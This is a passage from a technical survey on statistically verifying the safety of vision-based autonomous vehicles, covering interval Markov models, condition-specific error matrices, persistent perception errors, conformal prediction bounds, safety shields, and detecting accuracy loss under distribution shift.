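Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 frames in a bin. The 95% confidence interval for that bin's detection rate is about 88–92%. With 40 bins, each interval needs 99.875% confidence for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, which widens this one to about 87–93%. If the detection rate falls by four points within the bin, the interval widens further, to about 83–97%.

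Small bins have wide confidence intervals because they contain few frames, while large bins need more widening in the third step. In a test with an artificial detector, the detection probability followed a known curve and was 50% at 35 m. Around that distance, it changed by 12 percentage points within a 5 m bin but only 2.5 points within a 1 m bin.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true chance of a safe trip lies between the lowest and highest values the model checker returns. It requires a model of the controller and the car's motion that covers every real transition, which existing methods can provide. It also assumes that the widening in the third step is at least as large as the real change in the detection probability within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues have not proved this second assumption, but they report that it largely held in their experiments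 and leave the theory to future work.

The assumption can fail if the detection rate drops suddenly. Suppose a reflection hides the obstacle whenever the obstacle is in a certain strip 1 m wide, while the detection rate in the rest of a 5 m bin is 95%. The average for the bin is 76%, and a smooth curve over 200 m hardly changes because of the strip. The final interval will then be far above zero, the true rate within the strip.

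For the main experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues used a classification version of YOLO11, a widely used detector, in the CARLA driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 frames in 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs, each starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the crash probability between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence.

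| Model of the detector | Did its range contain the true chance of a safe trip? |
|---|---|
| Single probabilities | never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the fitted curve alone | not with small bins |
| Full method | with every bin size tested |

The fitted curve fails because its confidence interval describes the uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, and the real detection rates may not follow a logistic curve. The same method was nearly perfect with the artificial detector, whose detection rates did follow one. With that detector, the full method's ranges also contained the true value for every bin size, although they became quite wide with large bins.

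### Probabilistic contracts and new environments

One can read an interval model as a probabilistic contract, which specifies how often each estimate may occur in each state:

l(s, ŝ) ≤ P(ŝ in state s) ≤ u(s, ŝ)

The two obligations from the previous section still apply. For correctness, the model checker shows that the chance of failure is at most β for all probabilities within these bounds. For conformance, data must show that the network's real error rates fall within these bounds. An occasional bad estimate no longer invalidates the proof, because the contract allows for it.

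Conformance may be lost when the vehicle moves to a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore add a validation step. They first build an interval model from data and verify it, which guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − α in the data, that a trip is safe with probability at least 1 − β. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there still lie within the old intervals.

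This Bayesian calculation starts with a uniform prior over the error rates in each cell of the state space and updates it with the new counts. It then draws many sets of error rates from the posterior and computes the share that fall within the intervals. If the share for the whole model is 1 − γ, the old guarantee applies in the new environment with confidence 1 − γ. Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit, but they also lower the proven chance of a safe trip.

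The main test used a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint with noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. With 576 cells and 200 estimates per cell, the model checker proved a success probability of at least 69% from the most distant start. The validation confidence was between 65% and 78% in four unchanged environments. In ten environments where the estimates had a constant bias, the confidence was zero and the agent's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%.

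These ten cases were easy to recognise because the bias was at least 2.45 units and the goal had a radius of 2, so the agent was aiming outside the goal. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not establish whether these were inside or outside the model. The section "Accuracy after deployment" discusses gradual shifts during operation.

The reported confidences are also weaker than the theorem requires. Each is the median over all cells, which Peper and colleagues chose because cells with little data would dominate a minimum. But the old guarantee applies only if the error rates fit the intervals in all cells at once. The probability that they do is at most the smallest confidence for any cell, and with hundreds of cells it may be much lower. Similarly, the first step of the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a cell but, unlike Cleaveland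 and colleagues' method, not among the cells. The stated confidence therefore holds for each cell, but not necessarily for the whole model.

The proven bound depends heavily on the size of the cells. In one comparison, Peper and colleagues proved a success probability of only 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide and 99.98% for the same agent with cells half that width. A low bound may therefore mean only that the cells are too coarse. In their image-based example, the hill-climbing task MountainCar, they report a bound of 99.91% for two starting states, both close to the goal with the car already moving fast towards it.

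### A separate matrix for each condition

A confusion matrix also averages over the conditions in its data. Watson and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet recognises the heading in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A dataset with equal numbers of each would give an average of about 73%, which is too low for bright conditions and too high for dark ones.

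They build one Markov model per condition. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, and its summary consists of two parts. The vector b gives the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state. The matrix A gives the probability of surviving and ending up in each other state. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second term of b covers trips that survive the first scenario and fail in the second. In the simplest case, the probability of failure doesn't depend on the aircraft's starting position. If it is 1% on a bright stretch and 20% on a dark one, the probability of failure over a bright stretch followed by a dark one is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 20.8%. The full matrix also accounts for the possibility that the aircraft enters the dark stretch already off to one side.

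A program needs to compute each summary only once and can then combine the summaries to model long trips. Since the failure probability is a weighted sum of the entries of b, standard optimisation software can find the worst starting distribution. Engineers can also set a permitted failure probability and find the starting distributions that stay within it.

If the order of the scenarios is unknown, a probabilistic contract for each scenario can still bound the probability of failure. Suppose that whenever a property φ of the aircraft's distribution holds at the start of any scenario, the aircraft fails during that scenario with probability at most ε, and φ holds again for the distribution of survivors. Then the probability that the aircraft fails at some point during n scenarios, in any order, is at most nε. Watson and colleagues develop rules for such bounds, which they call acceleration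 rules. The approach needs an expert to list the conditions and a dataset for each one, and a condition missing from the list has no matrix.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Suppose a detector misses the obstacle in 10% of frames, and the car crashes if it misses all of the last five. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Now suppose that a miss is followed by another miss with a probability of 0.9, for instance because glare lasts for several frames. A detection is followed by a miss with a probability of 0.011, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. The probability of a crash is now

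0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066

This is more than 6,000 times as high, although the confusion matrix is the same. The matrix records how often each error occurs but not in what order.

Persistence can also lower the probability of a crash. If a single miss in the five frames caused a crash, the probability would be 41% with independent misses and 14% with persistent ones, because the persistent misses would be concentrated in fewer trips. But a controller that gets twenty images a second can usually correct a single error and fails when errors accumulate, so assuming independence usually makes the result too optimistic.

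The TaxiNet model assumes that the probability of each estimate depends only on the aircraft's current state, not on earlier errors. The models with separate matrices for each distance also ignore earlier errors, and Badithela's chapter leaves errors over several frames to future work. Peper and colleagues' model samples the environment's influence on the image independently at every step.

Interval models could account for persistent misses if the intervals were wide enough. In the thought experiment, the chance of a miss is 0.011 after a detection and 0.9 after a miss, so the interval would have to include both. The model checker would use the worst value in every frame and return 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for five misses in a row, nine times the true probability. Cleaveland and colleagues size their intervals for sampling error and for changes within a bin, so the interval here might run from 0.09 to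 0.11, which would give a bound of 0.11⁵ = 0.000016.

Persistence can also make the confidence intervals too narrow. The 181,000 frames come from only 500 runs. A 5 m bin contains roughly 4,300 frames, eight or nine from each run, and the formula for the confidence interval treats them all as independent. If the frames from one run always agree within a bin, the bin has only 500 independent observations, and the interval should be about three times as wide.

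Using a separate error matrix for each scenario accounts for persistent errors if their cause is one of the listed scenarios. Suppose the detector misses 90% of frames in fog and 1.1% otherwise, and one trip in ten is in fog. The overall miss rate is again 10%. With a separate matrix for fog, the model gives a crash probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.059, close to the value for persistent misses. But the model still treats errors within each scenario as independent, so it doesn't account for repeated errors caused by a shadow that lasts half a second.

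The worst-case proofs in the previous two sections hold for errors in any order, but they give no probability if the network exceeds the error limit.

One can keep the probabilities by adding memory to the state. If the state records whether the detector missed the previous frame, the thought experiment needs two miss rates, 0.011 after a detection and 0.9 after a miss, and a model checker returns the correct 0.066. If errors depend on more of the preceding frames, the model needs more states, and each state needs its own data. The data must also consist of sequences annotated at the detector's frame rate. The annotations in nuScenes are half a second apart, so they cannot show whether a detector that runs twenty times a second misses the same pedestrian in five successive frames.

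## Error bounds learned from calibration data

The largest error a network can make is often unknown, or too large to be useful as a bound. Conformal prediction computes a bound that a new error exceeds with at most a chosen probability, such as 5%. The method treats the network as a black box and doesn't assume that its errors follow any particular distribution. It needs calibration data, a set of cases with known true states that were not used in training.

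### The rank rule and its proof

Run the network on n calibration cases and give each a score, for instance the size of its error |ŝ − s|. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use as the bound q the score of rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted probability of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m, a new error is at most 0.8 m with a probability of at least 95%.

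The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

1. Sort all n + 1 scores, including the new one, and break ties at random. Because of exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
2. If its rank is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores come before it, so it is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score, which is q.
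3. The probability of a rank of k or lower is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

If k exceeds n, no score has that rank and the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for α = 5% and 399 for α = 0.25%. The proof doesn't depend on the network's quality, but a poor network gets a large bound.

### From one image to a whole trip

A bound that holds for 95% of images offers little protection over a whole trip. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 errors in a 20-step trip stay within the bound is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

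Engineers can limit the chance of any violation during the trip to 5% by allowing a 0.25% chance at each step and applying the union bound. This requires at least 399 calibration trajectories. With exactly 399, the bound for each step is the largest error at that step in any of them. The braking benchmark has 238 steps, so it would require 4,759 trajectories.

Alternatively, a whole trajectory can count as one case, with its worst error as the score:

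score = max over t of |ŝₜ − sₜ|

Now 19 trajectories are enough, however long the trip. Errors within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way, because only whole trajectories have to be exchangeable.

Both methods guarantee that at least 95% of trips contain no violation, but the union bound, which gives each step its own limit, often makes those limits wider than necessary. If the same few foggy trips cause the violations at every step, the chance of a violation on a trip is close to 0.25%, far below the 5% allowed. The worst-error score avoids this problem but gives every step the same limit. If errors are around 0.2 m on straight stretches and 2 m in bends, the limit is about 2 m everywhere. To let the limit vary, the engineer can divide each step's error by a weight before taking the maximum, then multiply the resulting limit by that weight. The weights must come from separate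 trajectories, because weights fitted to the calibration trajectories would make those trajectories' scores unusually small compared with a new trip's.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over all cases, and coverage can be far lower in particular states. Suppose 97% of taxiway images show the aircraft near the centre line, with errors of up to 0.4 m, and 3% show it near the edge, with errors of about 3 m. The 95th smallest of 99 errors will usually be no more than 0.4 m. Such a bound can cover 97% of all images but none of those near the edge, where the bound matters most. A separate bound for edge images solves this but requires at least 19 of them, or about 630 images overall if engineers collect them at random. No finite dataset contains enough cases for every state, so engineers calculate bounds for regions of states.

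The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. In practice, an engineer draws one set, computes one bound and uses it on every later trip. With the 95th smallest of 99 errors, the true coverage is below 95% for about 44% of the calibration sets one might draw, though rarely by more than a few percentage points. A stricter guarantee separates the two kinds of chance:

with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, a new trip stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α

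Achieving 95% coverage with 99% confidence from 99 trips requires using the largest of the 99 scores as the bound. Coverage is then below 95% only if all 99 scores fell in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%. This kind of guarantee needs at least 90 trips, compared with 19 for the averaged guarantee.

### Bounds that depend on the state

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) calculates an error bound for each region of the state space and uses these bounds in a proof about the closed-loop system. A trajectory's score for a region is its largest perception error while it is in that region. Each of the M regions gets a bound that a trajectory violates with probability at most α/M, so the union bound sums over a few regions instead of many time steps. A reachability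 tool then computes the reachable sets, allowing any error up to the region's bound. A trajectory can leave these sets only if at least one error exceeds its bound, which happens on at most 5% of trajectories when α = 0.05.

Even this theorem does not guarantee 95% coverage among the trips that enter a given region, because it limits violations as a share of all trips. With seven regions, it allows violations in each region on up to 0.7% of all trips. A region that only one trip in 200 enters could therefore have a violation on every visit.

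Waite and colleagues test their method on Mountain Car, where a network estimates the car's position from an image and the controller receives the true velocity. They trained the network on sharp images, then blurred the images in all 4,000 recorded trajectories. The guarantee still applies because it requires the calibration data, not the training data, to match the conditions of use. A search program chose the regions using 500 trajectories. The search prioritised small bounds in states that the car visits often or early in the trip, since early overestimates have the most time to grow. The researchers computed the bounds from another 1,500 trajectories and used the remaining 2,000 for testing.

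*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several state variables and lets the permitted violation rate differ between regions. Its second example is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. The example uses 1,000 trajectories to choose the regions, 1,000 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The table compares regional bounds with a method that weights time steps, using the version of each with the smallest reachable sets. All four results have a 95% coverage guarantee.

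| System and type of bound | Observed coverage | Total size of reachable sets | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, by time step | 94.2% | 5.51 | 48 h |
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 95.2% | 4.36 | 256 h |
| Racing car, by time step | 94.6% | 2.47 m² | 196 h |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 97.5% | 2.46 m² | 213 h |

Observed coverage is the share of test trips on which every error stayed within its bound, so the share of safe trips can be higher. The values slightly below 95% are within the range expected by chance.

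On Mountain Car, the regional bounds reduced the total size of the reachable sets by 21%, but verification took five times as long because a set that overlaps several regions splits into branches. With only two regions, the sets were larger than those of the time-based method. On the racing car, the regional bounds barely reduced the total size, but they raised the proven distance from the wall from 19.8 to 21.0 cm. The car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the reachable sets branch a great deal with either type of bound. Verifying 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, took 213 hours. Geng and colleagues cut this to 49 hours by merging branches more aggressively, but the proven distance fell to 9 cm.

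### Shields that act on sets of states

For a network that outputs classes, conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of an error bound. The usual score is small when the network gives the true class a high probability. The set for a new image contains every class whose score is at most q.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions. For every state and action, a model checker computes the probability of failing within the next five steps if all later actions are as safe as possible. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a limit λ. When perception returns a set of states, the shield permits only the actions that meet this limit in every state in the set.

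In the contract table for the taxiing aircraft, a set with (left, heading left) and (centre, heading straight) leaves only a right turn. A set with (left, heading left) and (right, heading right) leaves no action, so the aircraft needs a fallback, such as stopping or alerting a human operator.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot standing in for the taxiing aircraft. They used 825 of 5,500 images (15%) for calibration, with a guaranteed coverage of 95%, 99% or 99.5% per image. They computed the outcomes for up to 30 steps from a Markov model built on the network's results on test images, rather than counting failures on actual trips. Higher coverage made failure less likely but made the robot get stuck more often. The robot was more likely to complete its trip at 95% coverage than with an ordinary shield, which relies on the network's single best estimate,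 but less likely at 99% and 99.5% because it got stuck so often.

A promise per image weakens over a trip here too. If the errors are independent, all 30 sets contain the true state with a probability of 21% at 95% coverage and 86% at 99.5%. Scarbro and colleagues do prove a bound for whole trips, but only for perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck. The probability of failure within n steps is then at most

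1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

At their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, this comes to 96% for 30 steps, so it excludes very little.

They also acknowledge that they haven't established the guarantee for a single step. The calibration data represent a robot that chooses its actions at random without a shield, and a shielded robot visits different states.

### When the bound changes the controller

The same difficulty affects any controller that uses a conformal bound. Suppose an aircraft collects calibration data while keeping well away from parked vehicles, and the resulting bound is 0.4 m. A controller that relies on this bound passes close to the vehicles, which then hide part of the centre line, and errors reach 1.5 m. If the engineers recalibrate with these trips, the bound rises to 1.5 m, the controller keeps its distance again, and the errors fall back to 0.4 m. Each bound is correct for the controller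 that collected the data, but the engineers apply it to a different controller. The proof of coverage then fails at its first step, which requires the new trip to be exchangeable with the calibration trips.

Waite and colleagues avoid the problem by using the bound only in the proof. The controller never receives it and is the same during calibration and in use. However, any change to the controller requires new trajectories. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with data from a different controller to future work.

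If the controller does use the bound, engineers can recalibrate after every change, as Scarbro and colleagues suggest for their shield. The aircraft example shows that the bound may never settle. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind that provably converges if each update has a small enough effect, but the method does not guarantee coverage after each update. A vehicle could therefore be unsafe while engineers are still adjusting the bound. Adjusting the bound during operation has similar limits (see "Accuracy after deployment").

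### Calibrating for every position

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, make the score independent of the controller. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, has to cross a room without hitting chairs, which a pre-trained network marks with three-dimensional boxes. Each case is a whole room, and its score is the smallest margin that must be added to every side of the boxes for them to contain all the chairs, wherever the robot looks from. If a new room's score is at most q, boxes enlarged by q contain all the chairs along any route. In practice, Dixit and colleagues check a fixed set of sampled positions, and the route planner can be limited to the same set.

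Calibration on about 400 simulated rooms gave a guarantee, with 99% confidence over the choice of those rooms, that the robot would be safe in at least 85% of new rooms. The guarantee required a margin of 0.73 m on each side of an obstacle, so a chair half a metre wide would block almost 2 m. A version that averaged errors over positions needed a margin of only 0.02 m, but in simulation its rate of missed obstacles exceeded the permitted rate at every level tested.

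The robot could still get through the room because it treated a spot as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from every view so far contained it. This is safe because if each set of boxes contains all the chairs, so does their overlap.

In 30 real rooms, the robot was safe in 90% of trials, while the version with the averaged errors hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the guaranteed rate, since 27 successes are compatible with a true rate between 73% and 98%. The theorem also applies to real rooms only if the simulated rooms are representative of them. For each calibration room, the method requires every obstacle's true position and the network's outputs from many viewpoints, and it assumes that nothing moves. A pedestrian may react to the robot, so no fixed set of viewpoints covers everything the robot could see.

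### Allowing for a limited shift

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses how other agents react to an autonomous system's behavior. In its example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and plans to stay outside a safety radius around the predicted path. The pedestrian reacts to how the car drives, so changing the radius changes the car's plan, which in turn changes the prediction errors. The method updates the radius in small steps.

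1. Start with a radius that is known to be safe, such as 2 m.
2. Drive with the resulting plan many times and compute the conformal bound q from the prediction errors.
3. Calculate how far the pedestrian's path could shift if the plan changed. This is at most β times the largest change in the car's control commands, where β depends on how strongly the car and the pedestrian react.
4. Choose a new plan whose radius is at least q plus this shift, and repeat.

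Suppose q is 1.2 m and β is 3 m for each m/s² of change in acceleration. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s², a radius of 1.5 m is valid for it. The guarantee then holds for every successive plan, even if the radius never converges.

The limits on how people react are the weakest part of this argument. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the pedestrian's motion changes at a limited rate as the car's position and commands change. A pedestrian violates this assumption if a slight difference in the car's speed determines whether they cross or wait. β can also grow quickly with the number of steps in a trip, which makes the permitted changes very small. The method also needs a safe starting radius and many trips. For 95% coverage with 99% confidence, its formula requires more than 920 trips per update, about ten times the minimum of 90. The confidence must also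 cover every update, so with ten updates at 99% each, the chance that at least one radius is too small can be up to 10%. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same approach to controllers that use barrier functions.

A simpler correction is possible if engineers know a limit on how much the distribution of trips changes. If no event becomes more than three percentage points more likely under the new controller, a bound that covered 95% of trips still covers at least 92%. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* points out that methods based on such limits require exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions, which engineers rarely have before driving with the new controller.

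One can also weight each calibration trip by its probability under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each step, so if every action in a 20-step trip is twice as likely as before, the trip's weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. A handful of trips can therefore determine the bound. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of calculating such quantities, especially in high dimensions, has limited the practical use of conformal prediction under distribution shift. The weights also cannot account for trips that the old controller would never have made, because the calibration data contain none.

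## Accuracy after deployment

The guarantees in the previous sections depend on images that engineers collected before the vehicle went into service. Mitra and colleagues point out that such guarantees are valid only while the vehicle stays within a narrow operational design domain. The third question in the introduction was whether the network will still be right next year. Because images from next year are not yet available, answering this question requires either assuming a limit on how the world changes or relying on checks during operation.

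### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(o, s) of images o and true states s (called "labels" in machine learning) can change in three ways.

- Covariate shift: the images change, but each image still means the same thing. P(o) changes and P(s | o) stays the same. After the first snow, the camera takes pictures that were rare in training, and a snowy picture of a car 20 m ahead still shows a car 20 m ahead.
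- Label shift: the states occur with different frequencies, but each state looks the same as before. P(s) changes and P(o | s) stays the same. When the school term starts, more children wait at a crosswalk, and they look no different from those who waited there in the holidays.
- Concept shift: the same image now means something else. P(s | o) changes. Suppose a mechanic fits a lens with a focal length 10% shorter. A car 18 m ahead now covers as many pixels as a car 20 m ahead did before, so the network places it 2 m too far away.

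People who build monitors often use a finer classification. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish degraded images, caused by a faulty sensor or bad weather, from familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a detector trained on summer images. A third group is objects for which the network has no class, such as a dog crossing the road when the network was trained on a street dataset with no dog class. Noise reduction or a backup sensor can help with a degraded image, but neither helps the detector recognize pedestrians in winter coats. Any class the network assigns to the dog will be wrong, so the vehicle should not wait for a better answer.

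### How fast accuracy can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

"The network is right" is one such event. For a fixed network, the accuracy at time t therefore satisfies

|accuracy(t) − accuracy(0)| ≤ TV(Pₜ, P₀)

If the joint distribution of images and states moves by at most 0.001 a week, it moves by at most 0.02 in 20 weeks, so a network that starts at 98% accuracy is still at least 96% accurate. The bound covers all three kinds of shift because it uses the joint distribution. It assumes the worst case, in which all the probability that moves goes to images the network gets wrong.

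A similar bound holds for numerical estimates if the error has a maximum. If the error never exceeds 10 m, a distance of 0.02 can raise the mean error by at most 20 cm.

The bound is much weaker over a whole trip. If the distribution of the network's estimates moves by 0.001 in every state of a Markov model, the probability of a crash over the 238 steps of the braking benchmark can rise by up to 1 − 0.999²³⁸, or 21 percentage points. Few systems would come close to this, because a single changed estimate rarely causes a crash, but the bound on accuracy alone doesn't rule out an increase that large.

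### Who could know the 0.001?

Comparing old and new images directly doesn't give the distance. Two finite collections of camera images almost never share an image, so simple counting puts them as far apart as possible. A classifier trained to tell new images from old ones gives a lower bound on the distance, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. For example, if the classifier labels 60% of new images and 50% of old ones as new, the total variation distance is at least 0.1. The classifier also isn't given the true states, so it would miss the change of lens.

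With labels, engineers can measure accuracy directly instead of the distance. To measure an accuracy of 98% to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, they would need about 75,000 independent labelled images each week. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) report that labelling just over 10,000 images of a small robot car as safe or unsafe took 5 to 10 hours. At that speed, one person would need between 38 and 75 hours to label each week's images. The result would still describe only past weeks, and accuracy could change in an afternoon if a mechanic replaced a lens.

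A limit on the shift is more plausible if its cause is known. Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet's heading estimate is 91.25% accurate in bright images and 53.87% accurate in dark ones. If 20% of trips are in the dark in June and 50% in December, accuracy falls from 83.8% to 72.6%. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance between the two months' images is at most 0.3, the change in the share of dark trips. An airline knows its timetable and the time of sunset, so it could calculate this limit in advance. Spread over 26 weeks, this is about 0.012 a week, twelve times the rate in the example above. The airline would still have to assume that dark images in December resemble dark images in June.

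### Measured losses

The TaxiNet calculation combines measured accuracies with an invented timetable. The studies in the previous sections show how much accuracy a network can lose but not how soon, because they compare one condition with another and don't follow a network from month to month.

Mao and colleagues tested networks that label a camera image as safe or unsafe. The first system was a simulated racing car, which is safe while it is on the track. The second had to balance a pole on a cart, and the third was a Donkey Car, a small physical car that has to stay in the right-hand lane. The shifted images were another network's predictions of future camera images, so they had blur and distortion that the original training images did not. The table gives the share of unsafe images that the network labelled safe.

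| System | Normal images | Strongly shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 53% |
| Cart with pole | 0.5% | 22% |
| Donkey Car | 2.7% | 18% |

An average score can hide a dangerous loss of accuracy. On the Donkey Car, the F1 score, a common summary of a classifier's errors, fell only from 96% to 93%, while the share of dangers missed rose almost sevenfold.

A small further shift can greatly affect safety. In Peper and colleagues' waypoint example, increasing the bias in the estimates from 2.45 to 3 units cut the success rate from 50.5% to 2.5%.

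### Two worlds with the same images

Unlabeled images are easier to get than labels, but they can't be used alone to estimate accuracy after deployment without an assumption about the shift. For example, a network may estimate distances correctly with the car's original lens. If the new lens has a 10% shorter focal length and everything ahead of the car is also 10% closer, the images are the same, but the network's distances are now wrong. Any program that computes accuracy from the images alone returns the same number in both cases, however many images it uses.

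An assumption about the kind of shift makes it possible to estimate accuracy, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 70% of frames that contain one and in 5% of frames that don't. If 10% of frames contain a pedestrian, the detector reports one in 11.5% of all frames and is right in 92.5%. In September, the share of frames in which it reports a pedestrian rises to 24.5%.

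If this is a label shift, the detector's two rates have not changed, and the true share π of frames with a pedestrian follows from

0.70π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.245

which gives π = 0.30 and an accuracy of 87.5%. But perhaps there are as many pedestrians as before, and a low autumn sun causes false reports. The false-report rate must then have risen from 5% to 19.4%, and accuracy is 79.5%. The reports alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

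Monitors designed to detect errors without labels must therefore use other information. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) divides these monitors into three groups.

- Some learn from past failures. A second network, trained on images that the first one got right or wrong, predicts whether the first one is right now. This assumes that new failures resemble old ones.
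- Others look for contradictions, for example when one of two cameras detects an object and the other does not, or when an object disappears for a single frame. This fails if both cameras make the same mistake.
- The remaining monitors use the network's own uncertainty. Networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on data that differs from their training data, which is when the monitor is needed most.

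A second sensor can sometimes supply labels. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that finds the edges of the road with lidar and compares them with the camera network's output to measure the network's accuracy continuously. A vehicle that follows the same route every day can also use its own record, though the record must include earlier winters to be useful in winter. In another system they describe, a robot uses earlier visits to predict how well its pedestrian detector will work at a given place, and it is allowed to drive autonomously only where the predicted performance is good enough.

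### Adjusting an error bound during operation

If the true state becomes known a little later, a vehicle can correct its error bounds as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, starts from an ordinary conformal bound with a permitted error rate α. After each case it checks whether the true error exceeded the bound and updates

α′ = α + γ (target − error)

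where "error" is 1 if the bound was too small and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095, which makes the next bound wider. Each success raises α by 0.0005, so one miss balances 19 successes.

The long-run guarantee follows from two observations. The value of α can never fall below −γ or rise above 1 + γ, because the bound is infinite when α is negative and cannot be exceeded, and the prediction set is empty when α is above 1, which always counts as an error. Adding up all T updates then gives

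|share of errors − target| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of data. It doesn't require exchangeability, so it remains true if the weather changes or if the controller itself causes the shift (see "Error bounds learned from calibration data").

With the numbers above, the formula guarantees that the share of errors is within one percentage point of the 5% target after 10,000 frames, or a little over eight minutes at twenty frames a second. After the 238 frames of a braking manoeuvre, it guarantees only that the share is within 40 percentage points of the target.

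The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. A program that ignores the images and returns an infinite bound in 19 of every 20 frames and an empty set in the other has an error rate of exactly 5%. Starting at α = 0.05, six misses in a row are possible before the bound becomes infinite, and a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m in that time. After a long stretch of easy driving, α may have risen to 0.3, which allows 32 misses in a row.

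These figures assume that the vehicle learns the true distance immediately, but often it does so only after coming closer to the object. With a delay of three seconds, the first correction comes 60 frames late, and the car has travelled 60 m. In an emergency, the vehicle may not learn the true distance until it collides. The method is better suited to quantities that the vehicle can check often and soon, such as the predicted position of the car ahead half a second from now.

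### Alarms with a controlled false-alarm rate

A sequential test checks a stream of images and raises an alarm when they no longer look like the calibration data. It has to limit false alarms over the whole period of use, because an ordinary test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on every image at twenty images a second, would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average.

One solution treats the test as a series of fair bets. Suppose a program gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it looks, and 10% of normal images score above some threshold. The test starts with a capital of 1. It multiplies the capital by 3 if the next image scores above the threshold and by 7/9 if it doesn't. As long as nothing has changed, the average factor is

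0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

so the test cannot expect to gain. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, however long the test runs.

If the share of unfamiliar images rises to 30% at the start of the test, the capital grows by about 17% per image and typically reaches 1,000 after 45 images. If the share rises only to 12%, the capital shrinks with these bets and the alarm will probably never sound. Bets designed for 12% would detect the change, but they would need about 3,300 images.

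Both figures assume independent images, but successive frames show almost the same scene. If only one image per trip counts as independent, the test needs 45 trips to detect the large shift and 3,300 to detect the small one. Detection is also slow if the shift comes after a long normal period, because the test's capital has dwindled by then. A common variant never lets the capital fall below 1. It reacts faster, but guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 images.

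A working test detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong estimates. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, so they recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they detect. If a vehicle stops for every unusual cloud, its operators will soon switch the monitor off. The shorter lens may cause wrong estimates on images that look entirely familiar, and the test would miss these.

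### Monitors learned from a scenario program

Another approach is to describe the permitted conditions and check whether the vehicle is still within them. The conditions can be described in Scenic, a programming language for this purpose. A Scenic program specifies a distribution over scenes that vary in features such as the aircraft's starting position, the time of day, clouds and rain, and a simulator generates runs from it. According to Mitra and colleagues, such a program can precisely define an operational design domain.

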